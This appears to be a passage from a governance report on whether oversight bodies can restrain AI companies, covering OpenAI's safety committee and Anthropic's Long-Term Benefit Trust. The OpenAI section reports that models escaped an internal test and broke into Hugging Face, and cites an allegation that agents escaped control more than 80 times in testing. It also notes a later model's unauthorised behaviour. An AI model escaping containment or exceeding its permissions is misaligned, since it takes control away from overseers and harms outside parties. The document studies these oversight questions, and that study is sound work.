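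2. An amendment route closed to the owner also deserves fairly high confidence. Redstone and Ben & Jerry's new parent both used bylaws that they could rewrite alone. Hollinger survived the same tactic only because a judge intervened. The Times and The Wall Street Journal had closed routes, which kept their oversight bodies in existence for years but did not save their editors.

3. Cover for forced resignation matters a great deal, judging by the departures at The Times, The Wall Street Journal and Les Echos. There is much less evidence that closing the gap works, because no recorded dispute has tested the Journal's amended contract or Le Monde's newer rules. The nearest thing to a working example is the duty to publish an auditor's reasons for leaving, which made Super Micro's dispute public but did not keep its auditor.

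4. Consent before the act deserves moderate confidence. Oncor supports it, and Ben & Jerry's shows the weakness of suing afterwards, since its directors never reversed the transfer in Israel. At Hollinger a review after the fact did work, but the court acted before the sale closed. The Times and the Journal count against consent on its own, because the owner found a way round it.

5. Who picks and renews the members deserves moderate confidence, mostly because of the audit and central-bank research. The disputes themselves point both ways. Ben & Jerry's self-selecting directors fought their owner and the Journal's self-selecting committee mostly did not, while Hollinger's directors turned on the man who had picked most of them.

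6. The cost of defiance to the owner deserves moderate confidence as an explanation and low confidence as something a charter can create. It helped at Reuters in 1984 and at Super Micro, but a rich or determined owner may simply pay, as at The Washington Post and Le Journal du Dimanche. Most of the cost at Hollinger and Oncor came from the enforcer, so this feature is hard to separate from the one at the top of the list.

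7. Information by right deserves low confidence in the form that most firewalls use. The Journal's committee could question anyone and still learned of Brauchli's departure from Murdoch. Super Micro's audit committee did not hear promptly about some rehirings. A duty on the owner to report before acting would probably help more than a right to ask, but no dispute has tested one.

8. Own money and advisers deserve low confidence as a protection in themselves. The committees at Hollinger and CBS needed lawyers to go to court at all, and only Hollinger's won. The Journal's committee could have hired lawyers at the company's expense, but it had little to sue over once Brauchli had agreed to go.

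9. Freedom to speak publicly deserves low confidence on its own. Publicity helped Le Monde's journalists when their two owners were already at odds, and failed at Les Echos. It had most force at Super Micro, where the audience was investors who could sell their shares the same day.

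## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act before a model is released, the chief executive cannot abolish it alone, and two attorneys general can hold the company to its promises about the committee. But in November 2023 OpenAI's full board, which had more formal power than the committee has now, fired chief executive Sam Altman and had to reinstate him within five days.

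### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could offer investors capped profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members, so neither investors nor staff could vote a director out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, but had no board seat.

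By November 2023 the board had six members, including three insiders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day.

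Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

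No vote or court ruling had gone against the directors, and WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, found that they had acted within their discretion. But most of the company's value lay in employees who could resign and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. If the staff had left, the board would have had almost nobody to govern, whereas a newspaper owner who pushes out an editor still has the newspaper. The employees' letter claimed that the directors had told managers that the company's destruction could be "consistent with the mission". That may have been true, but the staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

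The episode is an imperfect test of a safety firewall. WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors also weakened their position by refusing to explain themselves to the staff whose support they needed. Still, the power to dismiss a popular chief executive is hard to use. The power to hold back one model may be more useful, since employees are unlikely to walk out over a three-week delay.

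### What the attorneys general obtained

The new board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, after a 90-day review, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and could delay launches, as Peters reported in The Verge. Altman left the committee. According to The Decoder, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

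At that point the committee's powers rested on a board resolution, which the board could have repealed. The committee gained outside backing because OpenAI wanted to remove the cap on its subsidiary's profits and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business and dropped the idea after both officials intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

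Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 in return for nearly identical commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four commitments that directly concern releases. Below, "the Foundation" is the nonprofit and "the company" is the business it controls.

A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This is a consent right, but the memorandum also requires it to be "consistent with current practice", which ties it to practices that outsiders had not seen.

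The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI therefore cannot answer the committee's objection by showing that it followed its own rules.

The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get. The committee's other members may be directors of the company.

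Finally, on safety and security issues the company's directors must consider "only the Mission" and may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". An ordinary director could lawfully consider how a delay would affect profits, but this clause rules that out. A director who sincerely thinks OpenAI is more careful than its rivals can still argue that releasing first serves the mission, and a court would struggle to tell that argument from a commercial one.

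Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and California can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and promptly send over amendments to the contract, but neither clause requires the attorney general's consent. Abolishing the power to halt releases would surely breach the promise that the committee "will continue to have" it, though smaller changes, such as shortening the committee's time to review a model, might not.

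### One model on its way to release

In the earlier example, a model turns out, a week before launch, to give usable instructions for making a poison. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out which dangers staff test for and what safeguards each level of danger requires.

The testers can report what they found, but they cannot stop the launch. Accounts differ on which team does this testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff that judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The panel advises, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive can cancel the launch or approve it against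 the panel's advice.

Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of a major release. The committee can ask for more data, which delays the release, or it can require a fix or block the release. The Foundation's board and the company's board could also step in, and the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors. The attorneys general could go to court, but they would probably learn about the problem after the launch.

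The committee is therefore the only body on this route, apart from the full boards, that can overrule a chief executive who wants to release. But it comes last, close to the launch date, and its briefing comes from people who have already decided to launch. If they say a late fix solved the poison problem, directors with other jobs may not know to ask how well anyone tested it. A worried tester could tell the directors directly, but the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 told its oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

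### Two delays that nobody opposed

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, its requests for information or data before its final review had delayed a model, and that there had been no pushback.

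Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee affects releases. The committee held up at least two models in under two years, whereas the Wall Street Journal's committee has not rejected an editor in almost two decades. Kolter was under oath, but showing that the committee worked well also helped OpenAI's case.

The lack of pushback makes the evidence harder to interpret. Executives may have accepted the delays because they knew the committee could insist, because they agreed with it, or because the delays were too short to matter. Kolter did not publicly say which models were delayed or for how long, so outsiders can't tell. Asking for more data is probably the committee's most practical tool, because it requires no accusation or vote. It works as long as the company would rather wait than release a model without an answer.

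### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

Staff had seen earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's technical report, says responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The test agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The break-in followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also traced the warnings back several weeks.

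It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. OpenAI has described only the committee's role after the attack. It said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". That is a weaker role than that of Hollinger's special committee, which ran its own investigation of Conrad Black. OpenAI ran this review and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, to assess the models' behaviour, and the two groups published their findings.

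The incident also shows that the power to stop a release has limits. OpenAI said the most capable model involved was a research prototype that it never meant to release, so the model would not have come to the committee for a launch decision. The committee's remit does cover "model development and deployment", and the Preparedness Framework applies to models used only inside the company, so in principle the committee could have demanded stricter rules for testing. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, written to comply with Californian and European law, which Not For Private Gain says mostly covers external releases. The legal penalties apply to that narrower document.

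In a July statement, OpenAI said it had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it uses for public models, to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also said it needed stronger monitoring during internal testing. In August it promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and slowed some training in the meantime.

OpenAI then released its next major model, Astra, in early September, although it had rated Astra's hacking ability as critical, the framework's top level. The framework was supposed to spell out the safeguards for such a model before one existed, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI rated Astra critical before spelling them out. The committee presumably approved the release, since it has the final say. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents, according to a TechCrunch article that Sizov (2026) relayed in Ukrainian.

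California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack, which OpenAI has described as unprecedented, "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. No court has ruled on these allegations.

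Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurances in 2025, much as John Biffen relied on Rupert Murdoch's in 1981, but Bonta sued about four months after the break-in. The lawsuit may have been easier to bring because it cites consumer-protection and nuisance law, so Bonta does not have to argue that the conditions he negotiated failed. He named both the company and the Foundation as defendants. That gives the Foundation's directors a strong reason to supervise more closely, but it also puts the Foundation on the same side of the lawsuit as the company it oversees.

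### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns from the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

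Jain is an executive, and as far as is publicly known, the company made this decision itself before the committee had to. A good system would normally work this way, because if a committee often has to stop models, the company isn't stopping them itself. Executives may also have expected the committee to refuse, but nothing published confirms or rules this out.

OpenAI also had an unusually strong interest in looking responsible that week. The delay became public a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and within about a day of Bonta's subpoena. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can persuade it to hold back a finished model, but almost no evidence about what would happen if persuasion failed.

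### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's board can remove the company's directors, but most of its members are company directors themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. If the committee's other members are the same as in 2024, three of its five also sit on the company's board.

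One of the three is D'Angelo. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only he kept a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that he holds shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. So although he has been willing to confront the chief executive, he may also gain financially from OpenAI's growth.

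The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, and put him on the committee. He once led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum and a public-relations move.

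On the day he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent in November and said AI labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now".

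Christiano is therefore free to speak, and he does. He has one vote on the committee and wants the whole industry to stop something OpenAI is doing. The committee has not publicly tried to stop it. Its explicit power covers releases, and halting research would require a broad reading of its role in "model development". If the members ever did halt research, it would be the first public test of the approval right against something the company badly wanted.

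### Staff, contracts and the missing report

Christiano and his colleagues are part-time directors who depend on help, and the memorandum gives the Foundation a strong right to it. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. This is similar to an American audit committee's right to set its own budget.

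Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. By September the Foundation had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so the remark doesn't prove that he thinks the committee is unimportant. The committee may borrow employees from the company without announcing it, but they would then return to the managers whose decisions they had been checking.

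The Foundation responds to such criticism by saying that the committee governs safety across all of OpenAI and that the attorneys general helped strengthen the arrangement. In November, OpenAI also let four outside research groups, including METR, begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work could give the committee a source of information besides the executives.

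Neither the contract that creates the approval right nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority is public. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so an enforcer can check its terms, but employees and outsiders can't. They don't know, for example, how long the committee gets to decide or what counts as a safety issue. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by SecurityWeek, that the term covers far more than existential dangers and includes chatbots that harm people's mental health. But his reading would not bind the company if the contract is narrower.

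The company also promised "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain had seen none by early September 2026 and expected the first around late October, a year after the restructuring. The first report does not appear to have come out since. The memorandum sets no date, so OpenAI could argue it still has time. The report would be an obvious place to say when the committee had intervened and whether anyone had warned it before July.

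### What a share listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would not by itself give the new shareholders control, because the Foundation holds the Class N shares, the only shares that can appoint the company's directors. The company cannot give other shares that vote without the Foundation's written approval.

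The Foundation's board could decide to give up its special shares, though. The Foundation would have to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or a cut in the rights of those shares, and the attorney general could then go to court. The trustees of Reuters also had a veto, but they exempted a buyer because they thought the agency needed the money. Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board of OpenAI's business, which might need money too.

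A listing might let outsiders read the terms of the approval right. A company that sells shares to the American public must normally file its important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it may black out sensitive parts. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive the listing.

The financial cost of refusing a release would also become visible. The Foundation funds its grants from its stake in the company, which is worth close to $200 billion. If the committee halted a major model and the shares fell by a tenth in a day, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper. The committee's members may not take that loss into account, because they too have a duty to consider only the mission. Employees have no such duty, and many would be watching the value of their own shares.

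## Could Anthropic's trust overrule the people who control the company?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects four of its seven directors. If all four voted together, they could overrule the founders or dismiss the chief executive. The founders alone cannot remove those directors. But founders and employees voting together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. No open dispute between the trust and anyone else is on record, so these powers are untested.

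### Trustees without shares

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors of such a corporation, but Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to change that. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, whose only real use is to elect directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow over time.

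The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Before choosing one, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. She can do so because the trust's power over the board, which is meant to restrain the executives, makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and so exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee.

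Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, who was also one of the original five, is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.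 Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, and the fifth seat was empty.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' main job is to pick directors, so experience of running large institutions is useful. But they also have to recognise when a director has been too relaxed about a dangerous model, and none of the four has made a career of AI safety.

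### A majority that lasted about a month

The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, according to Zinner. It filled the fourth seat in April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Anthropic presented the trust as an independent body that balances financial success with the public mission.

In May another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. This left three trust directors (Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell) and three others (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the charter then in force, under which the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on 7 October, so for about five months Dario Amodei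 would have decided any vote that split the board this way. The trustees could have ended this by appointing someone, and loops urged them to "get on filling that vacant seat".

Zinner's chart of the final prospectus also shows that one of the trust's four seats requires an extra approval. If the founders or their allies control that approval, the trustees can fill only three seats freely, the same number the founders fill with their votes.

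### What changed when the company sold shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its cover page in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, one share | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F, one share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
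| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The founders wanted Class F because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei had about 2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the share counts in Lichtenberg's article put the seven founders' combined stake at about a tenth. Each has promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Class F keeps its 50.1 per cent no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how much stock the founders give away.

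Reuters also had a single share that carried decisive votes, and its trustees held it. At Anthropic, the executives who run the company hold one such share and the trustees hold another, with each share carrying decisive votes on different matters.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote Class F, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Class F disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while Class T has no expiry date. After Class F disappears, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until then, and the trust to run it afterward.

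### The trust against outside investors

Suppose testers find a week before launch that a new Claude model gives usable instructions for making a poison. The trust's directors delay the launch for six months, the share price halves, and investors want to get rid of the trust.

Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic's stock, but it is Class N, which carries no general vote. All other investors hold Class A stock, which has 49.9 per cent of the vote. If they all backed a resolution the founders opposed, they would lose by 50.1 to 49.9. The same split applies to the three general board seats, so investors cannot elect a single director over the founders' opposition, and they have no vote on the trust's four seats.

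The investors' best opportunity would be a split among the founders. If 60 per cent of Class A votes then supported a rival candidate, 60 per cent of the Class F votes would count for that candidate too, and the investors would win the seat. They could win all three general seats this way but would still be one seat short of a majority.

Money gives investors more influence than votes do. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Several of its suppliers are also shareholders, and their contracts set conditions on financing and rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. The Reuters trustees gave way in 2007 because the agency was short of money. Anthropic is far from that position, since it expected to keep about $117 billion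 from the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it. A delay in two or three years, with that money spent, would be a harder test.

### The trust against the founders

If the founders want to launch the poison model and the trust's directors do not, the board votes four to three against launching. The same four directors could also replace Dario Amodei. The founders' 50.1 per cent does not help them, because ordinarily only the trust can elect or remove those four directors.

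This works only if all four seats are full and all four directors agree. If one director sides with the founders, the board votes four to three to launch. The trustees could remove that director, but the board would then be tied until they found a replacement, and the chief executive would break the tie if the old tie-break rule still applied. Three trustees would struggle to meet, dismiss a director, recruit another and call a board meeting within a week.

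The trustees cannot order the company to wait. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that model release decisions go to the board. A board can normally take up any issue, but someone has to raise it. OpenAI's safety committee has an express right to halt a release, although its members depend on the same executives for information.

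Anthropic's trustees have some formal access to information. The charter in force before the listing required the company to tell them in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. loops presumes this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both the trust's directors. They would be the natural people to ask how the testers' poison result had been resolved.

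The founders' majority of the general vote might let them restrict the directors with new bylaws, as Conrad Black and Shari Redstone did. A bylaw could not take away the trust's seats, because those are in the charter, and shareholders normally vote on a charter amendment only after the board has proposed it. But unless Anthropic's charter makes bylaws harder to change, the founders could try to make the board's procedures so demanding that four directors could not act. A court might then have to decide whether the founders had abused their position, as one did at Hollinger.

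### The trust against founders and employees together

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. That stock is Class E. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust loses if the employees side with the founders against it.

If four of the seven founders agree, they control the Class F vote. The trust's safety from the founders therefore depends largely on the employees, whom the trustees would have to persuade.

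OpenAI's employees had this power in 2023 without any shares designed for it, when their threat to leave brought Sam Altman back. Anthropic's version at least lets employees vote instead of threatening to leave. Those who doubted the founders could also vote against them without resigning, especially if the ballot were secret.

The protection is better than none, since Black alone could have met a two-thirds threshold at Hollinger, while Anthropic's founders need other people's agreement. But those people work for the founders, and many own shares that a long delay would make less valuable. In the example, they would probably hear the founders' case at a company meeting and the trustees' case, if at all, in a letter. On the other hand, many of Anthropic's staff joined because they were worried about AI, and some would know better than the trustees whether the poison problem was real. Nobody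 can say how they would vote, and the result may be different in a company of a few thousand people who share that worry than in a much larger one.

### Who can abolish the trust?

The trust's power to resist depends on who can end it, and that has changed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called the trust an experiment and said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have learned more, would have less need to adjust the design, and would face higher stakes.

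This is a reasonable worry for people inventing a new kind of body. Trustees who choose their own successors might be foolish or come under someone else's control, and without a way to overrule them, nobody could correct the mistake. Investors were also being asked to put billions of dollars into a company whose directors they would not choose.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis by AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices, later published thresholds from the company's charter. There were two routes. One required a set majority of the founders' voting stock, at least half of the Series A shares (held by early investors) and at least 75 per cent of the votes of the other preferred shares. The other required at least 85 per cent of all votes, excluding the trust's own. AI Lab Watch was not sure whether these were the supermajorities Anthropic had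 described, because the separate trust agreement might contain others.

Under the 85 per cent rule, anyone with slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes could stop the others from ending the trust. The founders would need the support of many investors to end it, and the investors could do so without the founders only if almost all of them agreed.

By October 2026 the charter no longer let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required supermajority votes from several classes of stock and the trust's own consent. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

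Since the listing, the combination that matters is the founders (Class F) and the employees (Class E). Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as "wickedly tricky" because several parties have to agree. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, since winning a staff vote against a former chairman of the Federal Reserve might be hard. But investors no longer have a part in the decision. If the old 85 per cent rule applied to the new general vote, the founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9 points, about 70 per cent of all Class A votes. An override by founders and employees requires no comparable support from the public.

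Fortune reported in June, five months before the listing, that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because investors had a "kill switch", the power to abolish the trust. The threat of abolition now comes from the company's managers and staff, who may care less about the share price than investors do and much more about keeping their own freedom to act. A trust that fears abolition will be careful not to offend them.

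### What outsiders can check

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the main case against the trust before the thresholds were known, arguing that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The objection still stands if "shareholders" is replaced with "founders and employees". But only a dispute could show that the trust has this power, and the lack of one may mean that the trustees and the founders agree.

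It would be fairer to ask Anthropic to publish the rules, as loops did when it requested both the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal was still describing the trust as opaque four days before the prospectus appeared.

The trustees' known decisions are appointments. They put Hastings and Narasimhan on the board and chose their own successors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Lichtenberg's October list of trustees no longer included Cuéllar. When Cuéllar joined, the departing trustee Zachary Robinson said he was grateful that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Anthropic published this statement in its own announcement, where a trustee would be unlikely to criticize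 the company. If the trustees have given advice on a particular model, outsiders could recognize its effect on the company's decisions only if someone described the advice.

No attorney general has the role at Anthropic that California's and Delaware's have at OpenAI. Anthropic was never a charity, so no official had to approve its structure or could ask for conditions before doing so. Delaware lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, and in a listed company $2 million of stock is enough. Investors could use this rule to defend safety or to object to a delay they thought had cost too much.

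### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic had one serious conflict in 2026, with the American government. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. In August a federal court in California ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

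In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of the University of California, Los Angeles, treats the confrontation as a test of corporate structure. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure but did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic, which had a less elaborate one and a leader willing to risk the business, did resist. Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

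That explains well why Anthropic refused. The trust is very unlikely to have been the reason, because the confrontation came in February, two months before the trust's fourth director took a seat. The founders themselves refused, so no one had to overrule them. The case therefore shows how Dario Amodei behaves under outside pressure, but it is little evidence of what the trustees would do if the pressure came from him.

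Two companies are also a small sample, and they differed in more than conviction and structure. Anthropic sells itself to businesses partly on its reputation for caution, which it might have damaged by giving in. Protecting that reputation probably wasn't the whole motive, since the refusal looked very dangerous in February, but principle and commercial interest could both have played a part. Amodei's conviction explains why Anthropic refused, and the court's ruling helps explain why it could keep refusing without being cut off indefinitely.

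Conviction is also hard to pass on. Anthropic's rules provide for the founders' eventual departure. Once fewer than three remain, Class F lapses and the trust's directors become by far the strongest group on the board. They will choose the next chief executive, who will have to respond if the government makes a similar demand.

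## What happened to AI safety teams and advisory bodies that had no powers of their own?

The people who test models at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot elect directors, as Anthropic's trustees do, or halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. The executives above them can cut their budget, move their work to another team or dismiss them.

Safety researchers also depend on their employer more than journalists do. A reporter can work on a story the owner dislikes with just a telephone, but a researcher studying whether a model hides its mistakes needs access to the model and a lot of time on chips that product teams also want. Executives decide who gets the chips, and usually also which findings the researcher may publish.

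Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, where companies hired idealistic people to build safeguards when their products might cause harm. These employees can improve the product and reassure regulators without having any say over whether it launches.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its best-known experiment, a weak model trained a far stronger one, to simulate humans supervising a more capable machine. Work like this needs OpenAI's strongest models, so the company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

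As worded, the promise was smaller than the headline figure suggests. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. The promise would then cover 20 units over four years, or about 5 a year. If the company's total grew to 300 units in 2024, the team's 5 units would be less than 2 per cent of it, and OpenAI could still say it had kept its promise. It could also leave most of the 20 units until the final year.

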